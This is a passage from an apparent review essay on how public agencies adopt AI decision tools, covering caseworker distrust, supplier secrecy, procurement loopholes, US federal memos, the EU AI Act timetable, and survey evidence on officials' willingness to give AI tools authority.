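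Participants' distrust stemmed partly from earlier systems, which they said managers had oversold and which turned out to be rigid and burdensome. One recalled that the government had developed a national child protection system, introduced around 2010, without involving any social workers, and that it failed. Another complained that records changed when managers authorised them, with words added to make them read better, so data collection seemed to serve the council rather than the families. Predictive tools had also disappointed some employers, and the London borough of Hackney had dropped one.

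Some evidence from the same interviews supports the leaders' explanation. Four of the five frontline practitioners had hardly come across AI at work, so they were rejecting tools they knew mainly by reputation. Many participants thought social workers needed more training in data and AI. Several people in policy and academia complained that practitioners did not see the value of the information they collected. One participant, who had left practice for a PhD, had since become more open to technology, though only for "very specific uses". The sample may lean towards people with strong views, since many were volunteers or belonged to one person's professional network.

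Poor understanding probably explains some of the objection, but not why well-informed people shared it or why sceptical workers asked for other kinds of AI. Training might correct a false belief about how a score works, but it would not shorten the forms workers have to fill in.

Workers who distrust a system can also distort its data. In adult social care, some assessments use a formula to turn a social worker's answers into an indicative budget. Wassall and colleagues report that practitioners who disagree with the result may adjust their answers until the formula gives the budget they want. A model trained on those records would learn from the adjusted answers. The study proposes letting practitioners enter the budget they think is right and then justify it, so that their disagreements can help correct the formula.

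### Courts and lawyers

Agencies also had to consider how outsiders would use a score. One American frontline participant had piloted a tool to help decide whether children in care could return to their parents. Staff expected lawyers to cite a favourable score in court even when caseworkers knew of current drug use or violence in the home.

Lawyers had advised some leaders and developers not to build new decision tools because the output might help someone who was suing the agency. This legal risk exists whether or not a tool works, and it might even be greater with an accurate tool, which would record every case in which staff were warned and did not act.

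One official added text to each score explaining what the score did and did not mean. Several wanted to involve lawyers earlier, because until then they had mostly dealt with them after somebody had sued. The manager whose child-maltreatment tool the director had stopped preferred to avoid lawyers, saying they "only consider the risks and not the benefits".

### A supplier that would not explain its scores

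An agency that buys a tool may be unable to find out how it works. One of the three agencies belonged to a city that had bought a tool for rating the condition of its roads. A council member noticed that investment based on the scores was going to some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked for an explanation, the supplier refused, calling the information "proprietary". The roads in those neighbourhoods might really have been worse, but the city had no easy way of telling.

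The official who told this story had learned from it to word contracts carefully. But it is hard to know what to demand before a tool exists, and officials feared that a supplier who disliked strict terms would sell to somebody else. The same official had heard companies say outright that being ethical was not profitable. Participants suggested making suppliers liable for lawsuits over their tools and creating a rating scheme so that agencies could learn from one another's experience.

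Some AI also arrived without anyone deciding to buy it, because suppliers added AI features to software the city already used, often without telling its users. One participant's job included finding out where in the city's departments this had happened.

The city got some help from federal guidance, drawing on a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to decide what to check before deployment. The official thought federal backing could give cities more leverage over AI suppliers, because companies had adapted to the institute's cybersecurity standards. But the official found many AI guidelines "very aspirational" because they called for posts, such as algorithm auditor, that many cities do not have.

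### The people a tool is for

Most participants had little or no contact with the communities their tools affected. One agency got advice from an outside research committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. Staff at another agency, which had no such committee, were unsure whom to invite, how to pay them and how to earn their trust. One manager there pointed out that meetings during office hours would exclude many people.

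Kawakami and colleagues list some participants as keen to involve community members, all of them research and development staff, not agency leaders. One had often seen "perfectly well-intentioned analysts" fail to understand residents who did speak up. Another expected the work to be emotionally harder for residents than for officials. This person said government was used to asking for opinions, but that letting residents help shape a model "still feels a little foreign".

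One leader worried that people with no technical background would sit through meetings without following them. Leaders had described frontline workers in similar terms. Yet those workers wanted a say in questions such as what a tool should predict, which are largely about what the service is trying to achieve. To answer them, workers need some explanation of the model but little expertise in building one.

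Kawakami and colleagues recommend training managers to work with caseworkers and residents, whereas existing efforts focus on training caseworkers to use the tools. They acknowledge that participants may not have been fully frank. They did not interview residents, lawyers or suppliers, so their evidence about those groups is second-hand.

### Purchases that skip review

When a city buys an AI tool, its purchasing rules determine which officials see the tool before anyone uses it. Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees about these rules between December 2023 and June 2024.

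For a large purchase, a city usually issues a request for proposals describing what it needs, and suppliers send in detailed bids. In one city, ten employees scored each supplier from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three suppliers for a live demonstration. After choosing a winner, a city negotiates a contract with it, which may settle who pays if someone sues over a biased tool.

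This process gives officials several chances to raise concerns, but it also commits the city early. Cities had to sign a contract before they could use paywalled systems. Three employees regretted the terms of a contract after harm became known, and cities often did not renegotiate. One city that was struggling to reach a supplier discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

Many AI tools reach cities by quicker routes, which leave officials with fewer chances to object.

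| Route | What the city may miss |
|---|---|
| Purchase below a set price | Competing bids and contract negotiation |
| Free online service | The same, so the supplier's standard terms apply |
| Donation | In some cities, any review by procurement staff |
| Joining another government's contract | Competing bids and, often, the chance to add terms |
| New feature in existing software | The decision to buy |

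One procurement director explained that price limits exist to "triage risk" by giving expensive projects closer scrutiny. But price is a poor guide to the risks of AI. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the company that provided it. The software company Palantir gave New Orleans a predictive policing system as a philanthropic gift.

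Johnson and colleagues conclude that most public-sector AI arrives by such routes. Their interviews make this plausible, but the researchers did not count purchases, and officials may not know whether their city has bought AI. One employee believed their city had never bought any, while colleagues said it had, so a survey of only one official per city could have produced either answer.

Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review to catch what ordinary purchasing missed. An employee who wants a tool, even a free one, contacts specialists in the IT department, who assess its risks. They may approve a low-risk tool within a day, but a high-risk one may need rules for its use, public reporting and regular monitoring. The reviewers still depend on the older purchasing system to find out about tools. One city was fairly confident of spotting AI because it had put the review inside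 a central online procurement system, but few of the cities were so centralised.

A city's existing rules also influenced what its officials worried about. In one city with a strong privacy programme, staff asked suppliers where their training data came from and whether people had consented to its use. Staff in cities without privacy or surveillance policies spoke much more favourably about AI for policing.

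### What officials can ask of a supplier

Cities that don't know what to ask can borrow questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that launched publicly in March 2024. Suppliers fill in its fact sheet to explain what data they used to train a system, how they tested it, how well it performed and what they did to make it fair. Its model contract requires suppliers to deal with AI incidents and to let governments monitor performance. Most of the cities planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. Neither document helps much when a city gets a tool as a free service, because the city has no bid or negotiation in which to raise it.

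Suppliers often refused to answer when employees asked for training data, for separate accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or whether the supplier would train its models on city data. Employees could not always judge the answers they did get. One department asked for a standard statistical measure of how well a model fitted its data, but then did not know what value would be good enough. Another team bought a chatbot without discussing with the supplier the risk that it would give people wrong information.

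When a supplier refused to share information, the outcome depended on how much authority the official had. An IT leader identified in the study as Rebecca worked in a city whose council had made AI reviews compulsory. Rebecca turned down a purchase after the supplier said that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, an answer the city's policy did not accept. Reviewers elsewhere could object to a purchase but not block it, and many purchases went ahead although the supplier had not met the city's standards. These reviewers may have been just as hesitant about AI as the officials who could refuse.

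Agencies could find a purchase easier to accept when the supplier is open about the tool's limitations. One company told a city about the limitations of its autonomous drones, and the city wrote its rules to keep the drones out of settings where they were inaccurate. This suggests that at least some hesitation is about missing information rather than the technology itself.

Someone also has to check that a tool works after the city has bought it. Suppliers often provided no evaluations, so a few cities did their own, and one had to invent measures for a gunshot detection system. Seven participants thought that suppliers should be responsible for monitoring and audits. A supplier has little reason to look hard for its own failures, though a small city may have no one able to do this work.

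The study leans towards large cities, and it caught their AI reviews in their first year, so the details have probably changed since.

### US federal rules in late 2026

The main rules on how federal agencies use AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo (M-25-21) from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It applies only to the federal executive branch, so it does not bind the state and local agencies in the interview studies. Even so, several of the city employees had drawn on earlier federal AI rules, issued by the Biden administration and since replaced by the Trump administration.

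In the memo, OMB presses agencies to adopt AI faster but sets extra duties for "high-impact" tools. A tool is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes a tool is high-impact if it is a principal basis for making decisions on federal benefits or access to public housing, detecting fraud against government services, or screening job applicants.

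A tool is not exempt just because a person makes the final decision, but an official can determine in writing that its output is not a principal basis for that decision. The August 2026 memo on federal hiring treated tools that only support an evaluation in a similar way. This distinction is hard to apply in practice because a score that staff describe as one factor among many could still determine the outcome of most close cases.

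Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt the minimum practices for high-impact tools, and they must stop using any tool that does not comply. Before deployment, an agency has to test the tool and assess its purpose, data, costs and likely effects, including those on civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not work on the tool reviews this assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must monitor the tool, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to get a human review and to appeal.

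Some of these duties address problems raised in the interviews. If an agency has no access to a supplier's code, model or data, it must test the tool from outside, by sending it queries and observing the results or by giving the supplier test data to run. The city with the road scores might have learned from a similar test whether the scores favoured wealthy areas. The provision for caseworkers is weaker. Agencies must, "where appropriate", give users and the public a way to submit feedback, and a comment form for a finished tool might be enough to comply.

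A small, short pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, though the agency should still follow them where it can. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. Chief AI officers are also responsible for promoting AI, so the person who grants exceptions has a professional interest in adoption. The memo does not give members of the public any rights of their own.

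OMB's companion memo, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025), covers purchasing. According to the OECD, it applies to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025. It does not cover national security systems or incidental uses of AI. It includes risk management duties, protections for interoperability and a preference for American AI. M-25-21 also advises agencies to seek contracts that stop suppliers from using federal data without permission to improve their commercial products. Some of the city employees had wanted to keep their data out of AI training, but suppliers had refused.

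The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, found that agencies and suppliers could struggle to combine AI guidance with existing procurement rules, particularly when deciding at what stage of a purchase to assess the risks. More rules therefore do not necessarily make buyers more confident.

### The European Union's timetable

The EU's AI Act applies more widely than the American memos because it covers local and national authorities as well as private companies. Its list of high-risk systems includes tools that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. Before using a high-risk system, public authorities must assess how it would affect fundamental rights (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*).

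That duty does not apply yet. The rules for this group of systems were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. The new timetable follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans on particular uses of AI, and a duty concerning staff's AI literacy |
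| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including eligibility for public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products listed in Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The amendment also softened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development. Managers who attribute caseworkers' doubts to poor understanding are therefore still expected to provide some training, but the requirement for what it achieves is weaker.

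Another change now allows organisations that use AI to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Without such data, an authority that suspects a tool disadvantages an ethnic group may be unable to check. The regulation cites tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example of where bias could shut people out.

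The timetable favours early buyers. An authority that puts a high-risk benefits tool into service before 2 December 2027, and does not significantly change its design, has until August 2030 to comply. If the authority introduces the tool later, it must meet the requirements from the start. A manager who wants the tool therefore has a reason to hurry, while a hesitant colleague can argue for waiting until the standards are ready.

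## How common is openness among officials, and what goes with adoption?

Interviews with a few dozen officials can show why they want or resist AI, but not how common those reasons are. Larger surveys give some idea, and they suggest that officials' support depends heavily on what the AI would do. They also suggest that an organisation's use of AI is more closely linked to its strategy, leadership and expertise than to whether its managers like AI in general.

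### Which uses local officials supported in 2020

In October 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 690 US local officials for *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (2021). The officials rated nine uses of AI from "very unsupportive" to "very supportive", or chose "no opinion". The table gives net support, which is the share in favour minus the share against.

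| Use of AI | Net support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Planning for natural disasters | +45 |
| Surveillance of military targets | +38 |
| Surveillance of criminal suspects | +20 |
| Responding to 911 emergency calls | +18 |
| Use of military force | −12 |
| Hiring and promoting local officials | −25 |
| Monitoring the general population for illegal behaviour | −27 |
| Decisions about prison sentences | −32 |

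More officials also opposed than supported the ninth use, decisions about the transplant list. This use is the most similar of the nine to matching people with housing, because both involve allocating something scarce. Yet most of the 13 Los Angeles policymakers ended up favouring AI matching or leaning towards it. They had seen a specific tool and its projected benefits, whereas the survey respondents were reacting to a general description.

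Horowitz and Kahn then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how support varies with one characteristic while holding others constant. Officials who worried about biased algorithms were less supportive of all nine uses. Those who put privacy ahead of gathering information were less supportive of every use except disaster planning. Neither party was consistently more supportive of AI. Republicans were more supportive of facial recognition for suspects and of AI in the use of military force, while Democrats were more supportive of using it for transplant lists and 911 calls.

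Officials with more experience of AI were more supportive of five of the nine uses. The paper's abstract also lists facial recognition among these uses, but its results table shows no such link, even at a looser significance threshold than usual (10 per cent instead of 5). The measure of experience was also very broad. Officials scored points for using AI at home or at work, and for using services such as Netflix that recommend films or music, so someone could count as experienced without ever having seen an AI decision tool.

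Support for a technology also differed from willingness to use it. Horowitz and Kahn asked officials whether they supported self-driving cars as a matter of policy and whether they would ride in one. About half gave matching answers, but 39 per cent were more willing to support the cars than to ride in them, and only 10 per cent were more willing to ride in them than to support them. Some officials may have overstated their support, or tried to keep an open mind about a technology they personally distrusted. A similar gap could arise in a public service if a director approves a risk score that they would not want to rely on as a caseworker.

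### Growing pessimism after ChatGPT

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, asked elected local officials the same questions before and after ChatGPT came out, surveying 524 in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. In 2022, 37 per cent expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be positive and 35 per cent expected it to be negative. In 2023, 22 per cent expected a positive effect and 55 per cent a negative one.

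Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent over the same period. Most of the change came from Republicans, whose support rose from 43 to 68 per cent.

These answers concern AI in society, so they do not show a fall in openness to AI decision tools. An official can fear AI's effect on jobs and still want its help sorting housing applications. Support for regulation is even harder to interpret, because an official might want strict rules so that agencies can use AI safely. For example, 52 per cent thought auditing hiring tools for bias would be beneficial, which would place a condition on using such tools rather than ban them.

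Many of these opinions were probably tentative, too. About 57 per cent of the officials thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52 per cent said they would not feel well enough informed to do so.

### How many managers report AI in use

Public managers are better placed to say what their organisations actually do. In March 2024, Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi surveyed 576 of them for *What factors influence perceived artificial intelligence adoption by public managers?* (2024), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The managers worked in Germany, Spain, France, the Netherlands, Austria, Poland and Sweden.

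| Number of AI projects | In use (% of managers) | Planned (% of managers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 21.0 |
| One | 19.1 | 11.8 |
| Two to five | 24.0 | 38.5 |
| More than five | 8.7 | 12.8 |
| Don't know or no answer | 14.6 | 15.8 |

51.8 per cent of managers reported at least one project in use, and 63.1 per cent reported at least one planned. The first figure depends on how one counts the 84 managers who did not know. Of the 492 who gave a number, 298 (61 per cent) reported at least one project in use. Leaving out the 84 assumes that their organisations use AI as often as the others. If none of them did, the figure would be 52 per cent, and if all of them did, 66 per cent.

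This is a share of managers, not of organisations, so a large ministry with many managers could appear in the sample several times. The sample is also not representative. It came from Dynata, a survey recruitment company that could supply at most 60 managers from each smaller country and about 100 from each larger one.

The definition of AI was also broad. The questionnaire's examples included search engines, virtual assistants and speech recognition, so a manager could report an AI project without having any AI decision tool. Managers could answer for their own team or department if they knew it better than the whole organisation. They might also have missed AI that their staff used unofficially. *GenAI in the shadows*, by Boucher, Tangi and colleagues, describes this practice among public employees who use generative AI for their own work.

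Around 60 per cent of managers reported an AI project in every size group above 20 employees, from organisations with fewer than 100 staff to those with more than 2,000. Only 12 of the managers who gave their organisation's size worked in a smaller one. The similar shares cast some doubt on the idea that AI is mainly for big organisations.

### What goes with adoption

Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi extended the technology-organisation-environment framework to find out what distinguishes organisations that use more AI. The framework, which researchers originally used to study how firms take up new technology, sorts possible influences into features of the technology, features of the organisation and pressures from outside. Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi added a fourth group, the manager's own attitudes to AI.

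Managers scored most of the factors by rating their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7. They used the same scale to rate whether their organisation had "extensively adopted AI" in services to citizens, internal operations and policy decisions. The outcome in the regression is the combined score on these three items, not the number of projects.

The table shows the results when all the factors are in the model together. The coefficient for expected benefits, 0.22, means that managers who scored one standard deviation higher on expected benefits tended to score 0.22 standard deviations higher on adoption, if they were alike on everything else in the model. (A standard deviation measures how spread out the answers are.)

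| Group | Factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Expected benefits | 0.22* |
| | Trustworthiness of the organisation's AI | 0.09 |
| | Capacity to handle data | −0.09* |
| Organisation | Clear AI strategy | 0.18* |
| | In-house expertise | 0.13* |
| | Leadership support | 0.12* |
| | Culture open to innovation | 0.10* |
| | Budget | −0.02 |
| Environment | Citizens' perceived need for AI services | 0.13* |
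| | National government support | 0.04 |
| | Competition with similar organisations | 0.01 |
| | Involvement of private companies | −0.03 |
| Individual | Positive attitude to AI | −0.10* |
| | Negative attitude to AI | 0.01 |

*Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.*

Six factors are associated with more adoption. Four are features of the organisation: strategy, expertise, leadership support and an innovative culture. The other two are expected benefits and citizens' perceived need. Expertise includes law, ethics and data governance as well as technical skill, and managers were less likely to report legal and ethical expertise than technical expertise.

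The lack of any link with budget is surprising, since officials often complain about money. The link may be missing because some AI costs little or nothing to start using, as in the US cities that Johnson and colleagues studied.

Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi list data capacity and a positive attitude among the factors with no significant link to adoption, but their full regression table shows small, statistically significant negative links for both. The two coefficients were almost exactly zero in models with fewer factors and became negative only when more were added. This can happen when factors are correlated with each other, so the results don't establish that good data or enthusiasm holds an organisation back.

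The overlap is clearest for trustworthiness. Its coefficient was 0.34 in a smaller model, the largest in the analysis, and fell to 0.09 in the full model. Managers who trusted their organisation's AI reported more adoption, but they also tended to report other things associated with adoption, such as benefits or a clear strategy. The drop therefore does not show that trust is irrelevant.

### Why a manager's attitude might not predict adoption

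US local officials who worried about bias and privacy were less supportive of AI, but European managers with a favourable attitude to AI did not report more adoption. These findings are compatible because Horowitz and Kahn measured what officials would support, while Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi measured what managers said their organisations had done.

Some managers who like AI may have no power to buy it, and others may have inherited a tool they dislike from a predecessor. The child welfare director who blocked a risk score could decide for the agency, but most managers can't. A survey that mixes senior executives with line managers could easily obscure the attitudes of the few people who decide whether to adopt a tool.

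The questions were also not about any particular decision. To measure attitude, Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi asked managers whether they were interested in using AI in their daily lives, whether it had many beneficial applications and whether it was dangerous. A manager could enjoy using a chatbot at home and still think a benefits agency should not score its claimants.

Another possibility is that a positive attitude leads managers to expect more benefits from AI at work, and those expectations lead to adoption. A model that holds expected benefits constant would then hide part of attitude's effect. This probably isn't the full explanation, because a positive attitude had no link with adoption in the smaller model either.

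### Why these surveys cannot show what causes adoption

Grimmelikhuijsen and Tangi write of factors that "contribute" to adoption and recommend that governments invest in leadership, strategy and expertise. That may be good advice, but everyone answered the survey only once, so it cannot show whether these factors came before adoption or after it. An organisation that already uses AI might write a strategy to manage its tools or hire experts to look after them.

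Some of the questions make this problem worse. One statement about strategy was that the adoption of AI programmes in the organisation "is well-planned", which is hard to agree with if the organisation has not adopted any. Managers also judged trustworthiness by saying whether AI in their organisation gave the desired outcomes, but those without AI had no outcomes to judge.

In every comparison, both measures also came from the same person. Two managers in one agency, with the same tools and strategy, could answer differently because one is proud of the agency and answers 6 to almost everything, while the other is fed up and answers 3. Their answers would make strategy and adoption appear to go together, even though they describe the same agency. To avoid this, researchers could count the tools from an independent source such as purchasing records. To learn whether having a strategy leads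 to more AI use, they could follow agencies over time and see whether those that adopt a strategy go on to use more AI than similar agencies that do not.

### Pressure from citizens and consultants

Expected benefits had the strongest link with adoption in the European survey. Madan and Ashok (2025), in *Making sense of AI benefits*, looked outside the organisation for the source of those expectations. Between April and June 2022, they surveyed people involved in digital projects across Canada's federal, provincial and municipal governments, and obtained 272 usable responses. They also interviewed 38 people, most of them officials.

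They theorised that public organisations adopt new ideas partly to appear legitimate. Pressure to adopt them could come from politicians and oversight bodies, citizens, professional networks, or the wish to imitate other organisations. Consultants might add to all of these pressures and also influence officials directly.

Of the pressures studied, only citizens' demands had a significant direct link with the expected benefits of AI, with a coefficient of 0.21, compared with less than 0.07 for each of the others. In interviews, officials said that ministers rarely asked for AI, and one explained that it was "fraught with political risk". Other governments offered few successes to imitate. One interviewee described most government AI as "little boutique experiments" that disappear after people celebrate them.

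Respondents who saw more pressure from consultants also reported more of every other kind of pressure. Interviewees described consultants pitching to political leaders and presenting case studies of savings elsewhere. But pressure from consultants had no significant direct link with expected benefits. Madan and Ashok conclude that consultants act through citizens' demands, for instance by telling officials what citizens have come to expect.

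This indirect route looks very weak. The link from consultants to citizens' demands is 0.129, and the link from those demands to expected benefits is 0.208. Their product is about 0.03, so even a large difference in consultant pressure would go with hardly any difference in expected benefits by this route. Some interviewees thought strict purchasing rules and experience with earlier technology protected their governments from sales pitches.

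Madan and Ashok take their results to mean that demand from citizens drives the early stages of AI adoption more than the technology itself does. The European survey gives this some support, since perceived citizen need was the only outside factor associated with adoption there. But both surveys measured citizen demand through officials' reports, and the European managers did not think demand was strong. Their average agreement that citizens wanted AI in services was 3.85 on the 7-point scale, just below the midpoint.

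The Canadian study is also weakened by having each respondent supply both sides of the comparison. Madan and Ashok ran a standard check for the bias this can cause and found no sign of it, though the check tends to catch only severe cases. Their questions about pressure were mostly about new technologies in general, and the outcome they measured was what respondents expected of AI, not whether their organisations had adopted it.

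Using AI may raise expectations of it. Respondents whose organisations already used AI expected more from it than those whose organisations did not use it, but respondents whose organisations were only running pilots expected no more than non-users. Interviewees explained that a pilot proves little until the IT department accepts the tool for regular use. It is also possible that organisations with higher expectations were more likely to get past the pilot stage.

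### Other surveys of officials

More recent surveys have mostly asked narrower questions. The research organisation CivicPulse, which also ran the 2020 survey for Horowitz and Kahn, surveyed 1,399 US local officials, including school board members, in September and October 2025. Its *Polarization in America* (2025) reports that only 22 per cent believed chatbots and AI assistants for residents' requests were effective, and 3 per cent reported using them.

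The question was about the impact such tools could have on civic participation, meaning residents' involvement in public activities. A chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection might work very well without increasing that involvement. Officials could also answer "neither negative nor positive", so the 78 per cent who did not give a positive answer were not necessarily against chatbots.

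Lack of experience might also explain the low rating, as CivicPulse acknowledges. The same survey found a similar pattern for election forums run by young people, which are unrelated to AI. Of all officials, 73 per cent rated the forums positively, compared with 91 per cent of those whose communities had them. Officials may come to like things after trying them, or communities may be more likely to try things that their officials already like.

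Other surveys suggest that AI has not been urgent for many local governments. In a University of Maryland survey on the priority local governments gave to developing or using AI, 5.4 per cent of the 634 answers were "high" and 27.3 per cent were "moderate". The other two-thirds were low priority or none. In a survey of more than 200 local government IT executives, 38 per cent said their government was "not prepared at all" to use AI safely, according to American City & County's *Are local governments prepared for AI?* (2024). An official in such a government might be open to a tool and still have good reason to wait.

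In small places too, officials' comfort with AI seems to depend on what it would be used for. In *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages. They were moderately comfortable with using AI to give people information and access, but much less comfortable with using it in democratic processes.

Legislators are harder to survey. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports that most of the 40 state legislators who responded to an anonymous poll in March 2026 said they used AI in their own work. Their individual adoption of AI does not show whether they would fund a risk score for a child welfare agency.

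Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 for *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of AI regulation, and 129 offices replied, a response rate of about 2 per cent. The respondents were fairly similar to state legislators as a whole but included slightly more Republicans. However, legislators interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, and comparing the two groups on party or other background characteristics would not reveal that.

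## How much authority are officials willing to give an AI tool?

Officials' support for an AI tool depends on its task and on how much authority it would have. In studies that compare levels of authority, officials mostly prefer a tool that supports their decisions to one that shares them or takes them over. They also seem more willing to hand over work that follows fixed rules than work that depends on dealing with people. A common explanation is that officials are defending their discretion, their freedom to decide cases within the rules. But they may also think the tool is unfit for the task, or fear being blamed for its mistakes.

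### From information to full automation

Suppose an 81-year-old woman has had a fall and asks her council for help at home. A caseworker must decide how many hours of care she gets each week. An AI tool trained on past cases could be used in that decision in four ways.

| Level of authority | What the tool does | What the caseworker does |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | Summarises her records and points out earlier falls | Decides on the hours |
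| Recommendation | Proposes six hours | Accepts, changes or rejects the proposal |
| Shared decision | Proposes six hours, which count for half of the result | Proposes ten hours, so she gets eight |
| Full automation | Sets six hours and sends her the letter | Nothing, unless she appeals |

The tool's formal authority can be written as a weight, w, between 0 and 1. If the tool proposes six hours and the caseworker proposes ten, the woman gets

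6w + 10(1 − w)

hours. This comes to ten hours if w is 0, eight if it is ½ and six if it is 1. A recommendation has a formal weight of 0, because the caseworker is free to ignore it. It may still have some influence, since a caseworker who sees "six hours" first might settle on eight instead of ten.

The weight also doesn't show who has to act. If the tool sends the letter after three days unless the caseworker stops it, the caseworker can still change six hours to ten. But in a busy week nobody looks at the file, and the tool's figure stands. The figure is formally a recommendation, but in most cases this arrangement works like full automation.

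A tool can gain authority without any change to its software. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI that is not confined to government, describes AI systems as assistants, arbiters or managers, depending on whether their output suggests, decides or directs what workers do. A system becomes a manager when people organise their work around its output by default, which can happen through workplace norms or colleagues' expectations as well as formal oversight. The home-care tool could take on this role if supervisors began asking caseworkers to explain every departure from its figure. One of the Los Angeles policymakers worried about a suggestion turning into a rule in this way.

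Researchers often contrast augmentation, where AI helps people with their work, with automation, where it does the work for them. Pevcin, Hržica and Debelak (2025), in *Navigating the Automation–Augmentation Paradox*, examine the tension between the two in Slovenian public management. Decisions shared between people and AI don't clearly belong to either category and may have their own advantages. *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making* looks at public hiring, where neither people nor AI are clearly better at deciding. It compares public managers' and an AI's assessments of 2,000 real job candidates, and the results suggest that combining these assessments may reduce ethnic bias.

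Combining a manager's assessment with an AI's helps when the two make different mistakes. If the manager marks a candidate six points too low and the AI marks the same candidate two points too high, the average is only two points too low. Averaging doesn't help if both mark the candidate six points too low.

### Where officials draw the line

*AI adoption in public administration*, an experiment published in *Government Information Quarterly*, directly compared these levels of authority for AI used in internal management, or how a public organisation runs itself and its staff. It measured how willing public managers were to implement AI for various management practices, and how willing other employees were to accept it.

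Both groups were mostly sceptical. They preferred AI to play a supporting role rather than make decisions, either alone or jointly with a person. They were more hesitant about using AI in practices that require interpersonal skills than in those that require technical skills. This suggests that officials would be more comfortable with AI drawing up a rota than handling a dispute between two colleagues.

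Managers were slightly more willing to implement extensive AI involvement than other employees were to accept it, mainly for practices that demand technical skills. However, managers would be using the AI to help run a team, while it might affect team members' own shifts or appraisals. In this respect, team members are more like benefit claimants than caseworkers. The gap might therefore be different for a tool that staff would use on other people's cases.

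Combining human and AI assessments in hiring might be fairer than leaving the choice to a manager. But officials dislike joint decisions, and this approach gives the AI more authority than they generally want it to have.

Managers outside government may accept slightly more AI authority than officials do. In *Do managers accept artificial intelligence?*, Gieselmann, Erdsiek and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with a total of 2,025 participants. They measured acceptance by how much risk managers saw in a use of AI and how willing they were to invest in it. Acceptance seemed to fall once the AI put decisions into effect without a person checking them first. In the home-care example, that happens when the tool sends the letter itself.

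The two findings are compatible. A manager might prefer a tool that supports decisions, tolerate one that shares them, and refuse one that acts alone. An experiment testing which role managers prefer would then show a preference for support, while one testing where acceptance drops sharply would show the drop between sharing decisions and acting alone.

Gieselmann and colleagues also found that managers saw more risk in using AI for human resources than for finance or marketing, and were less willing to invest in it. Public officials are similarly hesitant to use AI for interpersonal tasks, so this hesitation is probably not unique to government.

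Officials' reluctance does not amount to a general dislike of AI, since people who are happy to use AI for their own tasks can still object to it deciding what care somebody receives. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) surveyed public sector workers in several countries and found that 74 per cent had used some form of AI at work.

Agentic tools can act as well as advise, so it is more important to ask officials explicitly about authority. Medrano-Sánchez and Jara (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents as advanced decision support systems in public decision-making*, surveyed 93 Peruvian officials with national responsibilities. Those who valued AI agents more also tended to give higher ratings for decision-making, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean that both measures put the officials in the same order). But the study treats agents as a complement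 to human judgement, so an official could value such an agent highly and still not want it to approve a payment by itself.

### Managers and staff in a Taiwanese simulation

Most people in these studies were judging AI they had not used. In *A matter of perspective*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 600 working-age public sector employees in Taiwan for a 12-round online simulation and randomly assigned some of them an AI decision tool. Before and after the simulation, participants said how far they supported using AI for a range of organisational tasks.

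Managers were more supportive than staff at the start, and their support rose more after both groups tried the tool, so the gap between them widened.

Huang and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes instead of levels. In an invented example, managers' support rises from 60 to 70 on a 100-point scale, and staff's support rises from 50 to 54. The method subtracts the staff's rise of 4 points from the managers' rise of 10, which gives a difference of 6 points. The managers' initial 10-point lead does not affect the result.

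The researchers attribute the result to a person's position in the organisation. This goes further than the design allows, because they could randomise the tool but not who was a manager. Managers may be older or better educated than staff, or have more say over their own work, and any of these could affect how they respond to a new tool. The method removes differences between the groups that stay constant over time, but not differences in how people react to experience.

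In this simulation, staff warmed to AI less than managers did over the same 12 rounds. When an agency plans a pilot, managers who liked the tool when they tried it may therefore be wrong to assume that caseworkers will too. The gap might be wider in real work, since caseworkers usually have to enter the data and explain the results to clients.

The stakes in the simulation were also low. Participants received credits towards a prize lottery, and no member of the public lost a benefit or a home because of their choices. The simulation can show how people respond to working with a tool, but it shows little about how they would feel about being held responsible for its errors.

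### Benefits and social services in Estonia

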